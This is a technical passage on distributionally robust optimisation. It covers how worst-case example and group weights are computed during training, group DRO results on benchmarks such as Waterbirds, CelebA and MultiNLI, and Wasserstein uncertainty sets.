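A kind of recording that $P$ produces once in 10,000 draws has about a 61% chance of being missing from a sample of 5,000, but collecting more data from the same source will eventually supply it. If the source never produces it, neither more data nor a larger radius will help. Duchi and Namkoong call Wasserstein balls "satisfying" because they can include such inputs, but say the resulting problems are tractable only in restricted cases.

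## Computing the worst-case weights during training

DRO recomputes the worst-case weights at every update of the parameters. If each update uses all $n$ training examples, it goes as follows. Compute the loss of every example under the current parameters. Find the permitted weights $L_i^*$ that give the highest weighted loss. Then take a small step of size $\gamma$ down the gradient of that weighted loss, treating the weights as constants:

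$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_i^*\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

With all the weights equal to 1, this is a step of ERM.

### The gradient of a worst case

The gradient calculation can treat the weights as constants, even though they depend on $\theta$, because they already maximise the weighted loss. Readjusting them after a tiny change in $\theta$ gains almost nothing, just as a small step sideways from a hilltop hardly changes one's height, so the gradient comes entirely from the change in the losses.

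The chi-square ball allows a direct check. While no weight reaches 0, its worst-case loss is $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, and the derivative of this with respect to a single loss $\ell_i$ is

$$\frac1n\left[1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right],$$

which is exactly $L_i^*/n$. For the five recordings at $\rho = 0.25$, the hardest has weight 2.4, so its gradient enters the sum with a factor of 0.48, compared with 0.2 under ERM.

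With a weight cap, when two examples tie at the threshold, several sets of weights are equally bad and the worst-case loss has a kink with no single gradient. For a convex loss, any of these sets still gives a usable descent step (a "subgradient"). The KL penalty that Levy and colleagues add to the cap removes the kinks if the individual losses are smooth, which lets them use faster gradient methods.

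### Sorting, bisection and softmax

Computing the worst-case weights requires only sorting the losses when the weights are capped, and only a softmax over the losses when there is a KL penalty at a fixed temperature.

The chi-square ball needs a search. The worst weights are proportional to the excess of each loss over a threshold $\eta$, so the task is to find the $\eta$ that uses up the radius exactly. Levy and colleagues give the condition

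$$\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2 = (1+2\rho)\left(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right)^2.$$

At $\rho = 0.25$, the left side must be 1.5 times the squared average on the right. For the five losses, the ratio of the left side to the squared average is 1.20 at $\eta = -1$ and 2.39 at $\eta = 0$, so the correct $\eta$ lies between them. The midpoint, $-0.5$, gives 1.41, which is too low, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to $\eta = -0.4$. The excesses are then 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 2.4. They average 1, so they are the weights and need no rescaling.

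None of this takes long compared with computing the gradients of a large model. But each example's weight depends on the losses of all the examples, so a single step requires a slow pass through the whole dataset.

### What a batch leaves out

Ordinary training avoids a full pass over the data at each step by using a small random batch. This works because the batch's average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all the data. But if the worst-case weights are computed from only the examples in the batch, the resulting estimate of the worst-case loss is too low on average.

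For any fixed $\eta$, the CVaR formula is an ordinary average, so its batch values average out to its value on the full data. But each batch uses the $\eta$ that minimises its own value, so the batch estimates of CVaR are, on average, no higher than the full-data CVaR.

With $w = 5$, the worst-case loss on the five recordings is 2.0. The hardest recording appears in four of the ten possible batches of two. The worst-case loss is 2.0 in those four batches and 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 in the other six, which gives an average of 1.0 over all ten.

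| Batch size | Average worst-case loss at $w = 5$ | Average weight on the hardest recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5 |

The last column illustrates a general limit. In a batch of $m$ examples, the adversary can at most put all the weight on one example, which is $m$ times its ordinary share. The batch size therefore acts as a second weight cap, and a batch of one gives ERM whatever the first cap is. If $w = 100$ is meant to protect groups as small as 1% of the data, training with batches of 32 reduces the effective cap to at most 32. About 72% of those batches contain no examples from a given 1% group. At a low cap the underestimate is small. With $w = 2$, batches of two average 1.0 on the five recordings, compared with a true value of 1.02.

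Levy and colleagues show that if losses lie between 0 and $B$, the shortfall with batch size $m$ is at most of order $B\sqrt{w/m}$ for a weight cap $w$ and $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log m/m}$ for a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$. Doubling the cap therefore requires doubling the batch size to keep the same guarantee. For a chi-square penalty, the shortfall shrinks faster, like $1/m$. These bounds do not assume convexity, so they also cover neural networks.

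### Larger batches and multilevel estimates

The obvious remedy is a bigger batch. Levy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, once on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and once on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. For the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, they report these times to come within 2% of the best training objective, using four processors:

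| Batch size | Passes through the data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 |
| 50 | 5 | 116 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 |
| All examples | 180 | 380 |

Very small batches are slow mainly because of the overhead of many tiny steps. On the digits, though, batches of 10 never came within 2%, apparently because of the bias. Above 10, the bias was small in nearly every experiment, and much smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. Levy and colleagues found that batches understate the worst-case loss about as much as the theory predicts, but that the model minimising the understated loss is still close to the one that minimises the true worst-case loss. This is encouraging for practice, although the experiments used linear classifiers.

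They also analyse a multilevel Monte Carlo estimate, which starts from the gradient on a small batch and adds a correction from a larger batch of random size. The correction is the gradient on the larger batch minus the average of the gradients on its two halves, divided by the probability of having drawn that size. Most draws are small, and the division makes up for how rarely the large ones occur. With a starting batch of 10, the estimate matches the average gradient of a batch of 10,240 while using 110 examples per step on average, but it is noisy. For convex losses and a weight cap, the method has the best possible guarantee up to logarithmic factors. However, with a starting batch of 10 it failed to come within 2% on either dataset, and they conclude that plain batches work better.

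### Learning the threshold

The second form of CVaR, a minimum over $\theta$ and $\eta$, allows ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both at once. After drawing one example, the updates are:

- If its loss exceeds $\eta$, move $\theta$ against $w$ times its gradient and raise $\eta$ by $\gamma(w-1)$.
- Otherwise leave $\theta$ alone and lower $\eta$ by $\gamma$.

With a weight cap of $w = 10$, the threshold $\eta$ rises nine units for each loss above it and falls one unit for each loss below it. It stops drifting when one example in ten lies above it, which is the correct fraction for a cap of 10. Because $\eta$ carries over between steps, batches of one example cause no bias.

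The steps are noisy, however, because most examples produce no update and the rest produce one $w$ times as large. For the chi-square ball, the dual form in Duchi and Namkoong is jointly convex in $\theta$, $\eta$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the radius, but it divides by $\lambda$, so small values of $\lambda$ make the updates unstable. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that this version fails to converge in practice. Levy and colleagues instead split the range of $\lambda$ into intervals, each covering a factor of two, train on each in turn and keep the best result.

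### Storing a weight for every example

Primal-dual methods keep an explicit adversary and store a weight for each training example. At each step, the learner adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the objective, and the adversary adjusts the weights slightly to increase it. Because the weights carry over between steps, they reflect the whole dataset even though each step uses only part of it.

The drawback is that there are $n$ weights to learn. For the chi-square ball, the bound that Levy and colleagues quote for the method of Namkoong and Duchi grows like $1 + \rho n$. The bound stays small when $\rho$ is around $1/n$, the scale for preventing overfitting. Distribution shift requires a fixed radius, at which the bound grows in proportion to $n$ and the method has no guaranteed advantage over using all the data at every step. The table gives orders of magnitude for a weight cap and a convex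 loss, without constants or logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the worst-case loss.

| Method | Gradient computations |
|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| All data at every step | $n/\epsilon^2$ |
| Stored weights (primal-dual) | $n/\epsilon^2$ |
| Learned threshold | $w^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Multilevel estimate | $w/\epsilon^2$ |

No method that samples examples can improve on the worst-case guarantee in the last row by more than logarithmic factors. But these guarantees are a poor guide to speed here. Levy and colleagues note that a primal-dual method by Curi and colleagues did better in practice than the learned threshold.

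### Training a network to choose the weights

All these methods compute weights from losses alone, so two nearly identical recordings can get very different weights if one has a bad transcript. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) replace the adversary with a neural network that takes the example itself as input. The network is a language model that assigns a probability to each pair of text and label. They first fit it to the training data and keep a copy. The weight of an example is then its probability under the current network divided by its probability under the copy.

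As the classifier trains, the adversary network learns from the same examples, weighted by $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, and moves towards the KL worst case as far as its architecture allows. A single batch gives a poor estimate of the normalising sum for these weights, so Michel and colleagues use several recent batches. Using too few misses the rare large weights, while using too many includes outdated losses. The penalty does not guarantee that the adversary stays within a given radius, so when choosing the final model they discard any adversary whose estimated KL divergence exceeds $\log 10$, the radius that corresponds to a group making up 10% of the data.

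Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, drop the language model. Their network outputs a score for each example, and a softmax over the batch turns the scores into weights. This works for images too, and leaves one main setting, the strength of the KL penalty. They compared worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on film reviews with a misleading word added, on abusive tweets, and on photographs of birds and of faces:

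| Training method | Reviews | Tweets | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL ball | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Language-model adversary (2021) | 35.0 | 30.3 | – | – |
| Score-network adversary (2022) | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

The gains on text are large, though average accuracy on the review data fell from 95.1% to 86.6%. On the bird data, the lead over the KL ball is smaller than the variation between runs. The method roughly doubles the computation when the second network is as big as the first.

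Batch size matters here as well. In a separate test on the reviews, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 44.2% with batches of 64, while ERM reached 33.0%. (That ERM figure is far from the 2.2% in the main comparison, so the two sets of numbers should not be mixed.)

Surprisingly, Michel and colleagues found that training the adversary more made the classifier worse. In a toy problem with one rare group, they let the adversary take up to 100 steps for each step of the classifier, and worst-group accuracy fell, most of all with the larger adversaries. They attribute this to the adversary having enough time to find the true worst case and so concentrating weight on individual hard examples, like the methods it was meant to improve on. If so, the simulated shift depends on the adversary's size and training speed as well as on the penalty, and the penalty no longer corresponds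 to a definite radius.

### Changing the cap or radius during training

Training can begin with ERM and raise the cap gradually, since the losses of an untrained model give little indication of which examples are really hard. For a convex loss, this warm-up could save time but not improve the final worst-case loss, because training that converges reaches the same minimum from any starting point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the path that training takes can affect the result.

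Of these methods, the 2021 method comes closest to having a warm-up. The language model and its copy start out identical, so every weight is 1 and the first step is exactly a step of ERM. Michel and colleagues chose this starting point to stabilise early training. The penalty stays constant, and the weights spread out only as fast as the adversary learns.

Changing the batch size during training can also produce a schedule. Levy and colleagues mention a method by Ghosh and colleagues (2018) that enlarges the batch until it includes all the data. The nominal radius stays the same, but the limit of $m$ on any weight rises with the batch size. Enlarging batches midway to speed up training has the same effect, even if that isn't the intention. With a fixed KL temperature, the simulated shift instead becomes milder as the losses shrink.

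### Software and running times in 2025

The *dro* library, released by Liu and colleagues in 2025, fits linear and kernel models with a convex solver that handles all the examples together, so there is no batch bias. Liu and colleagues write that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, and the library fits these models approximately. Its 14 formulations include CVaR, chi-square and KL sets but no learned adversary. Exponential weights at a fixed temperature are also still used, for example in the 2026 work on quantum optimisation.

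Liu and colleagues report average solver times in seconds, before and after their speed-ups:

| Uncertainty set | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 1.84 → 0.18 | 32.2 → 2.25 |
| Total variation ball (limits the average of $\lvert L-1\rvert$) | 4.03 → 0.08 | 44.7 → 0.94 |
| CVaR over inputs only | 40.8 → 0.14 | over 7,200 → 2.68 |

For the KL ball, the speedup comes from passing the solver all $n$ constraints in one expression instead of building them in a loop, which doesn't change the answer. The much larger speedup in the last row, to 2.68 seconds, comes from solving an approximation to the original problem. The original has a variable for every pair of examples, or 100 million variables for 10,000 examples, while the library keeps only row and column totals and compares each example with its nearest neighbours.

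## Shifts between known groups of data

Labels that sort the training data into groups, such as each speaker's accent, can stop the adversary from gerrymandering single examples. It may then change the share of each group, but not the mix of examples inside it. This is group DRO. With $m$ groups, each with its own distribution $P_g$, the uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ whose shares $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses, so no mixture is worse than the worst group on its own, and the objective is

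$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

### Birds and backgrounds

To build what became a standard test case, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In this dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds such as gulls and pelicans from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a model that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time. Background and label have a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. Slides by Sagawa and colleagues give the test error of an ordinary model in each group:

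| Group | Training images | Error after ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.004 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.21 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.40 |

In the training proportions, the average error is only 0.027.

Suppose that the model will be used only on waterbirds on land. These are 56 of 4,795 images, so a cap on how much each image's weight can be multiplied would have to be about 86 to include this shift. With that cap, an adversary can put all the weight on 1.2% of the images. The model gets 2.7% wrong, so the adversary can choose only mistakes, and the worst-case error is 1.0 if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. The group adversary reaches 0.40, which is the error on a population that could really exist. Sagawa and colleagues describe their set as wider than the usual ball but with fewer degrees of freedom.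 Here the adversary chooses four group shares instead of 4,795 separate weights.

The difference also shows up in training. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) found that capped weights on single sentences raised a language model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) above 80, compared with 43 for ordinary training on a mixture with 10% of the target text. The sentences the model predicted worst were often garbled. For predicting who earns more than $50,000 in census records of 47,621 people, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 0.08 for ERM, 0.03 for DRO without groups and 0.56 for group DRO.

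The protection depends on the choice of groups. Grouping the bird images by background alone gives an error of 0.010 on land and 0.074 on water. The adversary would then put all the weight on the water images, and the 56 waterbirds on land would get none. Sagawa and colleagues therefore make each combination of label and background a separate group.

### The algorithm, line by line

Finding the worst group exactly at every step would require the loss of every training example. Sagawa and colleagues instead store one weight $q_g$ per group and repeat five lines:

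1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups.
2. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the current loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

If four groups each have weight 0.25, $\eta_q = 0.1$ and the chosen group's loss is 2.0, line 3 multiplies that group's weight by 1.22. After line 4, its weight is 0.289 and the other three groups each have weight 0.237.

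The multiplications accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of all the losses drawn from it so far. If two groups' losses stay at 0.2 and 0.6, then after 100 draws from each, the harder group has $e^{0.1 \times 100 \times 0.4} \approx 55$ times the weight of the other. The ratio keeps growing until the losses even out or one group has nearly all the weight. A KL penalty at temperature 1 would instead keep the ratio at $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. The step size $\eta_q$ therefore controls how fast the adversary reacts, but not the size of the simulated shift in the long run.

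Line 1 also means that training starts from group balancing rather than ERM, because while the weights are still equal, every group counts the same regardless of how many examples it has.

Primal-dual methods like this one work poorly when they must learn a weight for every example, but this one learns only $m$ weights. For convex losses, the error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, with a factor that grows slightly faster than $m$. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. Oren and colleagues had earlier switched fully to the worst permitted weights at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

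### When the network fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, starting from pretrained networks. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A second sentence containing a word such as "never" usually contradicts the first. The smallest of the six groups consists of 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

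The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
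| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI because the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. (Sagawa and colleagues describe it as no improvement on Waterbirds either, although their figures show a gain of 17 points.) On Waterbirds, ERM classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When every group's training loss is near zero, the adversary's weights have little effect, and the same model minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. The 40% error appears only on new images, so it is a failure to generalise,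 which no weighting of the training loss addresses directly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that group DRO ensures a low training loss on minority groups but can still produce a classifier as biased as one from ERM.

Regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training early, after a single pass through the images. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, while group DRO got 97.5%. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

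The lower rows of the table understate how well ERM can perform, because strong regularisation hurts it. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, switching from ERM to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively.

### Allowing for group size

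Even with a strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a handicap to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and the 3,498 landbirds on land get 0.03. The adversary thus keeps concentrating on the small group until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the large one. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was only 1.1 points. At $C = 4$ the correction went too far, and the small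 groups did better at the expense of the large ones. In ERM the same term would be a constant with no effect on training.

### What later comparisons found

Another option is to drop the adversary and give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. With this method, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, slightly behind group DRO, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM. They also prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution. However, nobody knows those weights in advance, and for non-convex losses they may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

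Two years later, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave the simple methods a more careful trial. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs of each. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxic ones more often mention an identity such as religion. These are the worst-group accuracies:

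| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice (guesses the groups) | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Sampling classes equally | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

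ERM reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so a good part of group DRO's original advantage probably came from less thorough tuning of ERM. Cutting the groups to equal size does at least as well as group DRO, even though it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. It also runs about seven times faster per pass and loses 1.5 points on average when regularisation is weak, compared with 10.3 for group DRO.

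*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) partly explains the improvement for linear classifiers that maximise the margin between classes. The boundary these classifiers learn depends on the most extreme examples. When extremes are common, a larger group has more of them and pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Discarding data from the larger group corrects this imbalance.

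MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next method. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so even a model that relies on them has to learn many other features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic a correction for such a mild correlation. Cutting every group to 1,521 pairs discards more than 95% of the data, whereas group DRO can shift the weights by an amount that depends on the losses.

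Another approach leaves most of the trained network unchanged. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested ordinary Waterbirds models on images of birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a model whose training data had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the final layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson therefore retrain only that layer, a logistic regression, on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. They report results that match or beat the best earlier methods with far less computation.

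Retraining the last layer works only if the useful features reach it. In an artificial task that pairs an easy digit with a harder photograph, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the photograph's label well when the digit predicted it perfectly in training. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they improve worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features selected from all the layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points to another requirement, group-balanced data.

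More recent work drops the assumption that the distribution within each group stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on a variant of Waterbirds in which the mix of species within the minority group changes. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, but the paper's own method, which lets the adversary alter the distribution inside each group as well as the groups' shares, did not. The census-data paper of 2025 makes a similar extension and raises worst-group accuracy from 0.56 to 0.61, though the margins of ±0.04 and ±0.06 overlap. Group DRO is still used as a starting point. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), for example, adapts its objective to training under privacy constraints.

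### Missing or wrong group labels

Group labels cost money, and some are wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes such as glasses, which together with hair colour define 64 groups. DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. A label that roughly tracks the right attribute can therefore be enough for DRO to improve on ERM.

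Without group labels, one can try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice (2021) first trains an ordinary model briefly, on the assumption that it will learn the spurious correlation first and get the exceptions wrong. A second model then trains on a dataset that repeats each misclassified example many times; Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 copies. In their tests it averaged 74.1% across the four datasets, barely above ERM at 73.5% and below equal sampling of classes at 76.2%, which needs no group labels either. Oren and colleagues instead clustered sentences into ten topics by the words they contain, and came close to the result they got with the true sources as groups. Clustering by content avoids confusing hard examples with bad ones, but the clusters may not match the shift that occurs.

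All the figures from Idrissi and colleagues, including those for methods that guess the groups, come from models whose settings were chosen on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO fell by 14.9 points to 65.6% and Just Train Twice by 19.7 points to 54.4%. ERM tuned on group-labelled validation data beats both of these results, so someone who can get only a few group labels should probably use them for validation. Even results tuned this way may be optimistic for Waterbirds, where the validation set has each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

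### Capping the group weights

Plain group DRO has no radius. Its uncertainty set always includes the case where one group is the whole population, even if that group makes up 1% of the training data and nobody expects it to exceed 10%. Oren and colleagues make the set adjustable by applying the weight cap to groups. If group $g$ has share $p_g$ of the training data, its worst-case share can be at most $p_g/\alpha$, which is $w\,p_g$ for a weight cap of $w$. The adversary gives the hardest groups their maximum share first, as it does with single examples.

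For the ERM model on Waterbirds, this gives the following worst cases. The last column shows what the same cap allows when it applies to single images.

| Cap $w$ | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Worst error, groups | Worst error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1.2% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 73.0% | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
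| 20 | 23.4% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 86 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 1.0 |

At a cap of 5, the two kinds of weighting are still close. The difference between them grows as the cap rises, so using groups matters most when preparing for a large shift. Above 86, the cap has no effect and the objective is plain group DRO.

Oren and colleagues found training unstable at small $\alpha$, so they used $\alpha = 0.2$ even when they wanted a smaller value. This capped each group's weight at 5 times its ordinary value. They also kept each weight from falling below a tenth of its ordinary value.

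### A minimum weight, and shifts beyond any mixture

Another way to control the size of the set is to put a floor under the weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) calls its version minimax risk extrapolation, or MM-REx. With $R_g$ for the risk (the expected loss) on group $g$, the weights $\lambda_g$ must add up to 1 and none may be below $\lambda_{\min}$. In the worst case every group gets the minimum and the hardest group also gets whatever is left, so the objective is

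$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_g R_g + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{g} R_g.$$

For two groups with risks of 0.2 and 0.6:

| Minimum weight | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.6 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The largest possible minimum weight, $1/m$, gives the plain average of the group risks. This differs from ERM unless the groups are equally large. On Waterbirds, the plain average error is 0.166 and ERM's is 0.027. A minimum of 0 gives group DRO. A negative minimum produces an objective higher than the risk on either group, which no mixture of the groups could do. It extends the line from the easier group through the harder one and estimates the risk beyond the harder group.

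Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red and green, shows the effect of allowing negative weights. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. A green digit is high 80% of the time in one training group and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Mixtures of the two groups cover 80% to 90%, and a minimum weight of −0.5 widens this range to 75% to 95%. Reaching 10% requires a weight of 8 on the first group and −7 on the second. If red is as reliable a sign of a low digit as green is of a high one, a classifier that uses only colour has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 on the training groups. The same weights then give $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, which is its error on the test data.

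In the paper's experiment, test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM, 22.3% for group DRO and 66.1% for MM-REx. Guessing gives 50%, and the best possible rule based on shape gives 75%. A variant that penalises the variance of the group risks reached 68.7%, and the paper recommends it as simpler and more stable. However, some of these results came from settings tuned on the test data. In a stricter benchmark that chooses settings using only the training groups, the variance penalty scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. The two were also within a percentage point of each other on three sets of photographs and drawings.

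Negative weights have the same drawback here as in the variance formula. In the two-group example with a minimum weight of −0.5, raising the easier group's risk from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the objective from 0.8 to 0.75. Doing worse on the easier group is useful when a spurious cue, such as colour, makes it easy. If the group is easy because its labels are cleaner, the method loses accuracy there without any benefit. The paper reports poor results on simulated data in which some groups are noisier than others.

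## Shifts that move the data instead of reweighting it

A speech recogniser trained on quiet recordings may have to work in noisy places, and reweighting those recordings cannot add noise to them. Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary change the examples themselves, as long as the average size of the changes stays within a budget $r$.

### An adversary with a travel budget

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Blanchet and colleagues compare it to moving a pile of sand into a hole, where the cost of each grain depends on how far it goes. If a transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$, the distance is

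$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|\big],$$

with the minimum taken over all plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$. The uncertainty set is the ball of all $Q$ with $W(P,Q) \le r$. An input missing from the training data makes an f-divergence infinite, but here it costs only the distance from existing examples. A ball of any positive radius therefore contains unseen inputs.

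Suppose that three recordings have background noise at levels 0, 1 and 2, and that the recogniser's loss is half the noise level.

| Shift | New noise levels | Average distance moved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All weight on the noisiest recording | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Every recording one level noisier | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Noisiest recording three levels noisier | 0, 1, 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
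| Every recording two levels noisier | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

An adversary that can only reweight the recordings cannot raise the loss above 1.0, but one that can move them adds $r/2$ to the loss for any $r$.

The second row shows that a Wasserstein ball also contains reweightings, but the radius they require grows with the distance the probability has to move. To raise the share of speakers with a rarer accent from 10% to 30%, the adversary has to move 20% of the probability from the common accent to the rarer one. If the two accents lie 10 units apart, this takes a radius of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A small radius therefore allows slight changes to every example but hardly any change in the mix of accents. Duchi and colleagues accordingly note that Wasserstein balls give no guarantee for subpopulations.

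### The radius as regularisation strength

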